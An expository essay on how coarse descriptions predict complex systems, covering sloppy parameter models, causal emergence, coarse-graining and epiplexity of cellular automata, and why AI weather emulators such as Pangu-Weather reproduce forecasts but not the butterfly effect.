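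*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) measures how parameters lose their importance. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how small parameter changes affect the probabilities of the observations. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and the larger its eigenvalue, the fewer observations are needed to determine that combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called "stiff", and those with small eigenvalues are called "sloppy".

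They first studied particles that hop along a line. Seven parameters give the probabilities of staying put or moving up to three sites in either direction. An observer who sees the particles after a single step can measure all seven equally well. After many steps, some combinations of the parameters become easier to measure and others much harder. The table follows from their formula for late times, assuming no average drift.

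| Combination of hopping probabilities | Effect of 100 times as many steps on its Fisher information |
|---|---|
| Rate at which particles appear or vanish | 1,000 times more |
| Drift | 10 times more |
| Diffusion constant | 10 times less |
| Skewness | 1,000 times less |
| Kurtosis | 100,000 times less |

The diffusion constant also gets harder to measure, but it is never zero while the motion is random, so it always matters more than the combinations below it. The diffusion equation therefore has terms only for the rate of appearance, the drift and the diffusion constant. If all seven probabilities are 1/7, the variance of a hop is 4. The variance is also 4 if the particle never moves exactly two sites and the other five probabilities are each 1/5. After 100 steps, the two models' densities at the starting point differ by only about 0.04%.

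Many models outside physics also have a few stiff parameter combinations and many sloppy ones. Machta and colleagues show this for models including one of signalling inside cells. Measuring some of that model's combinations would take about 10^10 times more data than measuring the stiffest. Such a model can make good predictions even when most of its parameters are unknown. But fields outside physics often have no clear gap between small and large scales, so there may be no systematic way to derive a shorter model from the long one.

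A parameter is also sloppy only for particular observations. If experimenters measure the reaction rates in a cell one at a time, a hierarchy need not appear. To predict the effect of a drug that changes a single rate, a researcher may need to know a parameter that hardly affected the earlier data.

### Where detail remains important

Averaging fails near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that point up (+1) or down (−1) and tend to align with their neighbours. Far above the critical temperature, distant spins are nearly independent, and the spins in a 64-by-64 block typically add up to about 64 in either direction. At the critical temperature, aligned regions of every size appear, and the typical total is about 2,500 in either direction. The ordinary central limit theorem no longer applies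 because the spins are strongly correlated across the whole block.

A short model still exists. Machta and colleagues gave the Ising model 13 parameters, consisting of a magnetic field and the strengths of the couplings between nearby spins. They simulated a 64-by-64 grid at the critical point and calculated the Fisher information from half of the spins, then a quarter, and so on. Two combinations of parameters, the distance from the critical temperature and the magnetic field, kept nearly all their importance, while the others became steadily less important.

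The same two combinations describe the statistics of density fluctuations in a fluid near its liquid–gas critical point, even though its molecules are nothing like magnetic spins. But both values must be specified very precisely. As the system approaches the critical point, the Fisher information about the field grows as the 7/4 power of the typical size of the fluctuations, so even a tiny field has a large effect.

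Turbulence has parameter-space compression but little compression of the state. In a pipe of a given shape, the flow of an incompressible fluid depends mainly on the Reynolds number. But the fluid contains swirls of every size from the width of the pipe down to a tiny fraction of it, with no gap to separate fast variables from slow ones. The equations also contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. If half of a block of fluid moves left at one metre a second and half moves right at the same speed, the average velocity is zero, as in still water, but the average squared velocity is one. The block averages are therefore not closed, and engineers have to add an approximate rule for the effect of the missing swirls.

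Chibbaro and Vulpiani regard the separation of scales as one of several lucky facts that let people understand the world. They give the pyramidal molecules ammonia, phosphine and arsine as a case where a short model fails because it leaves out the surroundings. Each molecule has three hydrogen atoms at the base and a different atom at the top, which could be on either side of the base. The quantum equations for the three isolated molecules differ only in the value of a parameter, and their solutions spread the molecule over both arrangements. Experimenters instead find arsine in one arrangement, because it interacts with the huge number of particles around it. The surroundings affect the sphere only through friction and a random force, but they determine which structure of arsine an experimenter sees.

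### Whether the coarse level can carry more causal information

A description that leaves out detail can predict its own future no better than the full description can. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has nevertheless argued, first with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, that it can carry more causal information, which he calls causal emergence. His measure, effective information, is the mutual information there would be between a system's current state and its next state if an experimenter set the system to each of its possible states equally often.

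In one four-state system, each of the first three states leads to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth never changes. If the system starts in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty for the first three states and none for the fourth, an average of 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states into one gives a coarse system with two states that never change. If it starts in each equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, more than in the detailed system.

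The gain comes from a change in the experiment. The experimenter chose one of the first three states in 75% of trials at the detailed level, but in only 50% at the coarse level. If the experimenter also chooses them in half of the trials at the detailed level, with each state chosen in one-sixth of trials, the mutual information there is exactly 1 bit. When the choices match, the coarse description never has higher mutual information than the detailed one, because merging states cannot add information.

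Eberhardt and Lee objected in 2022 that the equal weighting of states does not come from the system under study. They also pointed out that setting a coarse variable can be ambiguous, because the detailed states it merges may have different effects. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst had concluded in 2021 that effective information supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what observers can learn.

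In a 2017 paper, Hoel compared a coarse description to a good code for a communication channel. Every channel has a capacity, the most information it can carry under any choice of inputs, and inputs chosen using a coarse description can come closer to it. In the four-state example the capacity is 1 bit at both levels. Hoel's comparison is a reasonable argument for designing experiments around coarse variables, but it does not show that the coarse level has causal powers that the detailed level lacks. Rosas and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to quantify causation. Their closure condition avoids part of the dispute because it compares how well the two levels predict the same coarse future and does not score a description higher for having less noise.

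## Cellular automata: rules with no shortcut, and coarse descriptions of them

A forecaster can know everything about a cellular automaton, whereas nobody can measure all the molecules that strike a sphere in water. The automaton's state is a row of symbols that anyone can copy exactly, and its rule is deterministic and fits on one line. Of the four sources of unpredictability, infeasible computation is therefore the only one that applies.

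An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. All the cells change at once, and the new value of each depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied them in the 1980s, numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 30 has the outputs 00011110:

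| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1, the first four steps are:

- step 0: 000010000
- step 1: 000111000
- step 2: 001100100
- step 3: 011011110
- step 4: 110010001

In step 1, for example, the cell to the left of the original 1 has the combination 001, so it becomes 1. The centre column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and then looks like a record of coin tosses. Its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a short program can print its first million entries.

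Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their appearance. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state, and class 2 automata produce periodic or nested patterns. Class 3 automata, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random. In class 4, small structures travel across a regular background and collide. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call the assignment to classes somewhat subjective.

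### Shortcuts and irreducibility

Some rules have shortcuts. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. Over two steps, the starting cells two places away count once each, those one place away count twice, and the cell itself counts three times. Even counts cancel, leaving the cell itself and the two cells two places away. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after 1,024 steps a cell depends on only three starting cells, itself and the two that are 1,024 places away. Finding that one cell by running the rule step by step would take just over a million cell updates.

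Wolfram conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible and so have no such shortcut. He also argued that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this explains why physicists have had so much trouble with complex systems.

The strongest proofs concern rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that for any computer program, some starting row makes it carry out the same calculation. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single program can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Some questions about the long-run behaviour of rule 110 are therefore undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly for every starting row.

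In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore proved a similar result for continuous motion. He began with maps that shift a string of digits, as the doubling map does, but also rewrite a few digits near the point and use them to choose the direction of the shift. Such a map can imitate any computer, and Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can too. Questions about the particle's long-term motion are then undecidable even for someone who knows its starting state exactly, which is a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos.

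These results are about behaviour over unlimited time. Running rule 110 for a million steps gives its state at that point, and undecidability does not rule out a faster method. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, for lack of a better definition. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved a result closer to Wolfram's claim. They showed that a drastic shortcut for rule 110 on parallel computers would provide one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that all these problems have such shortcuts, but nobody has ruled it out.

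The irreducibility of rule 30 is a conjecture based on numerical experiments. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for solving three problems about its centre column. One is whether finding the nth entry always takes at least about n steps of work.

### Projecting blocks to single cells

Even if an automaton is irreducible, a short model may predict some coarse feature of it. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such models by dividing the row into blocks of N cells and replacing each block with a single symbol. They call the table that assigns a symbol to each block a projection, P. If A is the original rule, they need a coarse rule B such that, for every starting row a,

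P(A^N a) = B(P a).

A^N means N steps of rule A. Running A for N steps and then projecting must give the same row as projecting first and then running B for one step. A coarse description that passes this test has closure, and its forecasts are exact.

One of their examples turns rule 146, which looks random, into rule 128, which belongs to class 1. Rule 146 gives 1 for the combinations 001, 100 and 111, and 0 for the rest. The projection replaces each block of three cells with 1 if the block is 111, and with 0 otherwise.

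Rule 146 can produce three 1s in a row only from five 1s in a row. If the first 1 came from 001, the next combination would start with 01, but both 010 and 011 give 0. If the first came from 100, the second could come only from 001, and the third would then fail in the same way. So the first must come from 111, and the other two must as well. By the same reasoning, the five 1s come only from seven, and the seven only from nine. After three steps, a block therefore holds 111 exactly when that block and both its neighbours held 111 at the start. Rule 128 makes a cell 1 exactly when the cell and both its neighbours are 1, so it is the coarse rule.

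Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut, since a cell is 1 after t steps only if all 2t + 1 starting cells around it were 1. We can therefore predict, without simulating rule 146, what happens to a run of 21 ones that fills seven blocks. It shrinks to five blocks, then three, then one, and is gone after 12 steps of rule 146.

### What survives the projection

The coarse rule is exact, but for most starting rows it leaves almost nothing to predict, because the coarse row soon becomes almost blank while rule 146 goes on producing random-looking patterns. If coin tosses decide the starting cells, one block in eight is 111 at the start, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. Israeli and Goldenfeld also changed a few starting cells in a way that the projection hides. The effect on the detailed pattern spread without limit, but the coarse row stayed the same.

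Other projections of rule 146 discard only distinctions that have no long-term effect. With blocks of 11 cells, these projections eliminate 652 of the 2,048 possible blocks. Naming one of the remaining 1,396 blocks takes 10.4 bits instead of 11, so the record is only 5% shorter. The coarse rule is as complex as the original.

Rule 184 is a better case for coarse-graining, although it was not hard to predict in the first place. It models traffic on a single lane, where a 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and kept only the number of cars in each block. A block with one car and empty blocks on both sides is empty two steps later, whichever cell the car was in. The coarse rule exactly tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which are probably what a traffic engineer would want to know about.

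For rule 110, the only elementary rule they knew to be universal, the simplest projection gives much less information. Under rule 110, the string 01010 can appear only in the starting row. A projection that replaces 01010 with 1 and every other five-cell block with 0 therefore leads to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. The resulting model correctly predicts only that 01010 will not appear after the starting row.

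Knowing which strings never appear can also speed up a simulation. A table that gives the result of 21 steps for every set of three 21-cell blocks can leave out the blocks that rule 110 never produces. Israeli and Goldenfeld estimate that this reduces the table to about 3% of its full size. The full table has 2^63 entries, so about 3 × 10^17 would remain. Wolfram calls such savings "superficial reducibility" because they reduce the work by a constant factor but still require running the rule.

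A more interesting example is Albert and Culik's 14-state universal automaton. Its construction leaves some entries in the rule table free, and Israeli and Goldenfeld set these to leave the cell unchanged. They then found a projection to four states in which nothing ever changes. The coarse row shows three kinds of persistent structure in the original but omits the more complicated activity around them.

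They also describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole automaton is irreducible if rule 110 is, but a projection that ignores the letters is easy to predict. An irreducible system can therefore have a predictable coarse description simply because the description omits the irreducible part.

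### How many rules have a coarse description

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a projection for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some in all four classes. In the transitions they mapped between elementary rules, a simple rule was never coarse-grained into a more complex one. They found no projection for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or 0 and 1 exchanged. Rule 154 belongs to class 2, so even a rule that doesn't look random can be hard to coarse-grain.

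The number of projections to two symbols grows with block size, from 65,536 for four cells to 3.4 × 10^38 for seven. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a program that avoids trying them all by assigning symbols to blocks one at a time and abandoning a partial projection as soon as it breaks the condition. On a laptop, the program found every coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. Of these, 56 were new, all with blocks of five or six cells. Many of the new ones lead to rule 0 or rule 255, which means only that some string never appears.

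The same 16 rules still had no known coarse-graining. Nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so these rules may only need larger blocks. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they do, and conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. They point out that the table for blocks of four cells contains 16,384 bits, all determined by the eight bits of the original rule. Tables structured this way are much easier to project than random ones. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a projection to two symbols, compared with one in 16 million random four-state automata.

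Their evidence for larger blocks is numerical, and part of it counts only blocks that never appear. The argument also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. The large table has a short description only because someone can fill it in by running the rule, which is the computation a forecaster hopes to avoid.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists usually want only coarse information. In *Prediction*, Sornette and Osorio (2010) support this with the example of the air in an office. Each of its roughly 10^25 molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the ideal gas law relates the air's pressure to its volume and temperature. The example is good, but they overstate the case when they write that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable at a coarse level. The predictable features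 that Israeli and Goldenfeld found in it amount to strings that never appear. Sornette and Osorio also wrongly equate irreducibility with having no description shorter than the output. Rule 30's output has a very short description, whether or not a shortcut exists for computing it.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact coarse forecasts. A forecaster without enough computing power to run the rule might accept some errors and want the best model they can run. Finzi and colleagues define this model with a two-part code in which both parts are subject to a time limit.

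Let X be random data, and let T be the number of steps a program may take. A program P qualifies if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability of any possible value of the data and can also produce random samples. Among the programs that qualify, P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

As in any two-part code, the terms are the lengths of the model and of the encoded data. Their values at the minimum have separate names:

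- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with computation time T can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. A record of n fair coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the tosses better than a very short one that gives every outcome the same probability. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has nearly the same two values for observers limited to polynomial time. Both quantities are small for a strictly alternating sequence.

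Proving that data can have high epiplexity is difficult. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Logarithmic growth is very slow, since doubling the length adds only a constant amount.

In practice nobody can search through all programs, so epiplexity is estimated with trained neural networks. A network's loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the network's current predictions. The simpler of the two estimates is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. For example, if the loss falls linearly from 1 bit to 0.5 bits over the first 10 million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 2.5 million bits. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

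The area estimates the length of the model but does not rigorously bound it. A second method trains one network on samples drawn from another and counts the bits needed to transmit those samples. This gives an explicit code for the trained network but usually takes two to ten times as long. The area is typically several times larger than the second estimate, though the two mostly rank data sets in the same order.

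### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues applied these measures to three elementary automata. They trained transformers to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. To remove short-lived patterns, they produced each starting row by running the automaton for 1,000 steps from a random state. They estimated the two quantities for 100 million tokens of output, or about 1.6 million rows.

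| Rule | Wolfram's class | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | 3 | Low | High | Does not fall |
| 54 | 4 | High | Medium | Keeps falling slowly |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because it sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the flips cancel, and the row has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel across the row and collide, so a network can keep improving by learning more about them.

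The high entropy for rule 30 measures what these networks could learn to do in a single jump of 48 steps. Calculating those steps directly on 64 cells takes only 3,072 table lookups, while the largest networks in the experiment perform tens of millions of operations for every cell they predict. If the search had covered all programs with that much computing time, it would have included a short one that runs rule 30 exactly, and the entropy would have been almost zero. Finzi and colleagues' definition allows this kind of restriction, because it can use a limited family of models in place of a time limit.

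Such networks can predict Rule 30 over shorter times. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict eight steps as well as theory allows, though it did worse at recovering the starting row from the result.

Finzi and colleagues also trained networks to predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The networks reached the lowest possible loss in each case, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. That growth would be expected if the networks tried every way of filling in the hidden cells and eliminated those that disagreed with the output seen so far. The estimated epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells. Although the rule and an instruction to hide some cells are enough to produce the data, predicting the data requires a method for working out the hidden cells.

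### When the exact rule becomes affordable

A forecaster with a small computing budget may therefore need a longer model than one with a large budget. To test this, Finzi and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer on rule 54, this time over 64 steps. One predicted the final row directly, while the other first wrote out 15 intermediate rows, so that each prediction covered only four steps. The researchers counted the extra rows as part of both the computation and the length of the code.

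At small budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total code, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and total code length and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the exact rule and applied it repeatedly, while the direct networks had learned a growing collection of gliders and collisions.

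The drop occurs where the best model changes from one kind of network to the other, and no single network changed its method during the experiment. The explanation also relies on code lengths, which cannot show what a network has learned. Writing out two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, probably because each jump was still too long to justify the extra rows.

They propose a formal definition of emergence based on this effect. It compares two observers, one with much more computing power than the other. A system is emergent if both find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but over many steps the observer with less computing power finds more, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets larger. The experiment used rows of only one size, so it could not test whether the gap grows with system size.

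Finzi and colleagues' main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a two-dimensional grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Someone without enough computing power to run these rules can still make useful forecasts by learning to recognise stable blocks, oscillators and gliders. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the patterns.

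They also expect this kind of drop to be uncommon. With natural data and realistic compute limits, more computation usually lets a network find more structure, because any short exact rule would take far too much computation to run.

### Weak emergence

In the 1997 paper "Weak Emergence", the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced the term for large-scale states that can be derived only by simulation. One of his examples is the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. It grows and changes for 1,103 steps before settling down, and the only known way to discover this was to run it.

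This definition requires that no shortcut exists, which is very hard to prove. Before anyone noticed the cancellation in rule 150, its state after 1,024 steps might have seemed weakly emergent. So most claims that something is weakly emergent are provisional.

The work on coarse-graining supports Bedau's decision to apply the term "weakly emergent" to particular large-scale states instead of whole systems, because the same rule can have some features that are weakly emergent and others that are not. In rule 146, a short proof gives the lifetime of a long run of 1s, so that lifetime is not weakly emergent, but predicting the exact pattern around the run may well require a simulation.

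Under Bedau's definition, a state can be weakly emergent without having any structure that a forecaster could learn. If rule 30 is irreducible, the number of 1s in part of its row after a million steps could qualify as easily as the outcome of a glider collision in rule 54. Epiplexity distinguishes these cases, at least for the networks that Finzi and colleagues tested. Those networks learned almost no structure from rule 30's evolution over 48 steps, but a great deal from rule 54's. Weak emergence concerns the computation needed for an exact derivation, and a forecaster who cannot do that much computation also needs to know whether there is an approximate model that requires less.

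### Real patterns

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing every bit, whether or not anyone can find that description. His examples include the Game of Life, in which a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. On an otherwise empty board, we can predict without updating any cells that the glider will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal after 4,000 steps. Such predictions are riskier on a crowded board, where something may be in the glider's way, but they still take much less computation than running the rules.

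Gliders would be hard to justify if efficiency meant only the length of a description. The shortest description of a long game is usually the starting board and the rules, which do not mention gliders. On a board of 100 by 100 cells, listing 1,000 steps takes 10 million bits, while the starting board takes 10,000 and the rules only a few more. Adding a catalogue of gliders and collisions would make this shorter description longer. The catalogue is useful because it saves computation. Dennett emphasised this saving but did not build it into a formal measure.

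Time-bounded codes provide such a measure. The best model is the short exact one if the observer can run the rules; otherwise that model is useless, and the best one may be a long list of patterns that leaves some errors. The time limit also deals with a problem in Dennett's phrase "whether or not anyone can find that description". By his standard, the output of a pseudorandom generator contains a real pattern, even though no feasible method could use it to forecast.

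Once the budget and the family of models are fixed, the length of the best code is a fact about the data, even if it is hard to calculate. This answers the objection that patterns are subjective because they depend on the observer's computer. Israeli and Goldenfeld reach a similar position on coarse-graining. The automaton determines which projections are valid, and the observer chooses among them. For example, someone studying rule 184 can choose to track the number of cars in each block because the rule makes that number predictable, but being interested in an arbitrary projection would not make it valid.

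## The weather: chaotic in detail, forecast by models that leave detail out

Forecasters can't copy the state of the atmosphere exactly, as they could a cellular automaton's, so they estimate it from observations and a recent forecast. They then use a computer to solve the governing equations, which they know fairly well. In the past few years, neural networks trained on records of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on many common measures of accuracy. The networks use a coarse description of the atmosphere, which is probably part of why they succeed.

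### Lorenz's two arguments

In the three equations for convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963, each halving of the initial error adds the same amount of time to the forecast, so better measurement always helps.

In 1969 Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that better measurements would eventually stop improving weather forecasts. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and the small ones turn over faster than the large ones. An error in the smallest eddies soon makes the forecast for them completely wrong. The error then spreads to eddies twice their size, and on to larger ones, until it reaches whole weather systems. Observing even smaller eddies delays this only by the time the error takes to spread through them, which is very short.

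The delays add up to a finite total. In the standard theory of turbulence, the typical speed of an eddy of size L is proportional to L^(1/3), so its turnover time (size divided by speed) is proportional to L^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the error spends one turnover time at each size and the largest eddies take a time τ, the limit is

T = τ(1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) = τ/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ.

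With a τ of five days, for example, the limit would be 13.5 days. Knowing the eddies of the ten largest sizes perfectly would allow forecasts up to 13.4 days ahead, and knowing all the smaller eddies would add only about three hours.

The sum is finite only if small eddies turn over fast enough, which depends on how the wind's energy is spread over the scales. The factor of 0.63 applies if the energy falls as the 5/3 power of the wavenumber, the number of waves that fit into a given distance. Selz and Craig (2026) report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that observations show this pattern below about 400 km, but a steeper fall, with the third power, on larger scales. With the steeper fall, eddies of every size would take about equally long to turn over, so each further halving would add as much time as the last, as in the 1963 system. The series therefore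 shows how a finite limit can arise from the small scales, but it is too simple to give the limit for the real atmosphere.

People use the name "butterfly effect" for both arguments. Researchers who test weather models usually mean the second, in which smaller initial errors grow at a faster rate.

In detailed simulations, errors grow fastest in thunderstorms and other places where moist air rises and releases heat. Selz and Craig describe three stages. Within 6 to 12 hours, tiny errors completely change the pattern of clouds. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then spread the errors to the surrounding air. Over the following days, the errors grow to the size of weather systems and finally of the planet.

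Selz and Craig measured this growth with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, on a grid fine enough to simulate individual storms. They started five runs from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the present state. In the first 12 hours, the energy of the wind differences between the runs grew by about five orders of magnitude. Energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the differences in speed grew roughly 300-fold, or about eight doublings. Larger errors double about once a day. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in measurement, which is about ten doublings, would extend forecasts by ten days. In ICON, about eight of those ten doublings happened in half a day.

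### The two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early global atmospheric model doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave the limit. The limit has lasted better than the five-day doubling time, since errors in current models double about five times as fast.

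Later estimates are similar or somewhat longer. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that cutting errors in the starting state to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations that resolve storms, nearly identical runs stopped diverging after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states (an ensemble) removes some random error and can leave a little skill until about day 23. Slowly changing parts of the system, such as the ocean, can make some features of the weather predictable for longer.

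All these estimates come from models, because measuring the limit directly would require a second Earth, identical except for a tiny disturbance. Vonich and Hakim also cite recent criticism of Lorenz's 1969 model, which left out friction and the large-scale temperature contrasts that drive mid-latitude storms. Lorenz later acknowledged such shortcomings.

Errors in the starting state, rather than the butterfly effect, usually limit forecasts today. These errors are so large that their own growth, at about one doubling a day, outpaces any error that spreads up from individual storms. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023), the butterfly effect would become the limit, on average, if forecasters reduced the starting errors to 10–20% of their current size.

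### How weather emulators work

An emulator is a fast model fitted to the behaviour of a system, or of a slow simulation, and used in its place. Weather emulators are trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most use about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

Pangu-Weather, published in 2023, describes the atmosphere on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. At each point it stores temperature, humidity, two components of the wind, and geopotential (which gives the height of a pressure level) at 13 levels, plus four variables at the surface. The full state is about 72 million numbers. A neural network takes in this state and outputs the state a fixed time later. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its output and the ERA5 state for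 that time.

To forecast further ahead, the user feeds the output back in. Pangu has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Longer steps give better forecasts, so a 31-hour forecast uses the 24-hour, 6-hour and 1-hour networks once each. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the state six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. Its network passes information between points on a mesh that covers the globe.

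Neither emulator contains the equations of motion. Pangu has about 260 million adjustable parameters, far more than are needed to state the equations. But the record of hourly states over thirty-nine years contains about 2.4 × 10^13 numbers, some 90,000 for every parameter. Pangu also takes little computing to run. One of Selz and Craig's three-day experiments took 16 processor-hours with Pangu and 2,900 with ICON on a grid of similar spacing.

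Researchers had long doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. One reason was van den Dool's estimate that finding a close match for the present weather would take about 10^30 years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give several reasons why 40 years turned out to be enough for emulators trained on past weather. An emulator does not need a close match, because it fits a smooth rule for a single time step and can apply that rule to states it has never seen. It can also learn from similar events in other regions, so each day of the record supplies many examples. Van den Dool's estimate therefore sets no lower limit on the data that other methods need, and no theory yet predicts how much data an emulator needs.

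Their third explanation is that the training data omit the fast, small-scale motions that make errors grow quickly.

### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig's 2023 study compared how Pangu and ICON respond to errors in the starting state. The two models agreed fairly well when the errors were of the usual size, but not when they were a thousand times smaller. In Pangu, the energy of the wind differences then grew only threefold in three days and was still about five orders of magnitude below the level in ICON. Someone who trusted Pangu would conclude that good enough measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely, as they can for the 1963 equations. Yet Pangu's three-day wind forecasts in the experiment were at least as accurate as ICON's.

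A network cannot learn the effect of a tiny difference in the atmosphere's state from ERA5, because the record contains errors about as large as those in ordinary forecasts and the real atmosphere never returns to almost exactly the same state. Selz and Craig therefore expected other emulators to have the same defect.

Their 2026 study tested six emulators, including GraphCast and a hybrid called NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a network for smaller processes such as clouds. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny errors did not grow quickly at first. In others they did, but the resulting differences were spread over the globe as noise, whereas in ICON they were concentrated where it rained. In NeuralGCM and one other emulator, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the same network on an ordinary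 processor instead of a graphics chip, so rounding errors had caused it.

After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in all the models. This later growth matters most for current forecasts, so an emulator can be adequate for forecasting next week's weather but useless for finding the limit of predictability. Selz and Craig caution that the missing effect may matter more in the tropics and in some extreme situations.

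### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that emulators can also run backwards. They trained one network to predict the state of the atmosphere 24 hours later and an identical one to predict it 24 hours earlier. They counted the predictions as skilful while the anomaly correlation was above 0.6. This score compares the predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average, here for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, about 5.5 km up. The forecasts were skilful for 9.1 days and the "backcasts" for 6.5.

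The laws of planetary motion can be used to calculate backwards in time as easily as forwards. This is harder for the atmosphere, which loses energy to friction and mixing that erase small details. Heat spreading along a metal bar shows the difficulty. If a ripple in the temperature shrinks to a tenth of its height in an hour, a ripple half as long shrinks to a ten-thousandth. A computer that runs the equation backwards must multiply the shorter ripple by 10,000 every hour, along with any error in it. In calculations like this, the errors in any realistic measurement soon overwhelm the result.

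Emulators trained on PlaSim, a simplified climate simulation that is not corrected with observations, could also predict the past, but again less well than the future. The result was therefore not unique to ERA5, whose reconstruction is continually corrected in this way.

To find out why backcasting works, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a ring of eight slow variables, each coupled to 32 fast ones. The slow variables represent large-scale weather. The team trained 12 networks of the same design on data equivalent to about 600 years. Six predicted forwards and six backwards. Half the networks received only the slow variables and half received all 264. Their time steps were equivalent to 36 minutes, three hours or six hours. The table compares the two extremes.

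| | Slow variables only, six-hour steps | All variables, 36-minute steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error in the slow variables | Low | About 7 times higher |
| Backcasts | Skilful | Blow up |
| Growth of tiny errors | Same rate whatever their size | Faster for smaller errors |
| Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables | About an eighth of the true value | Close to the true value |

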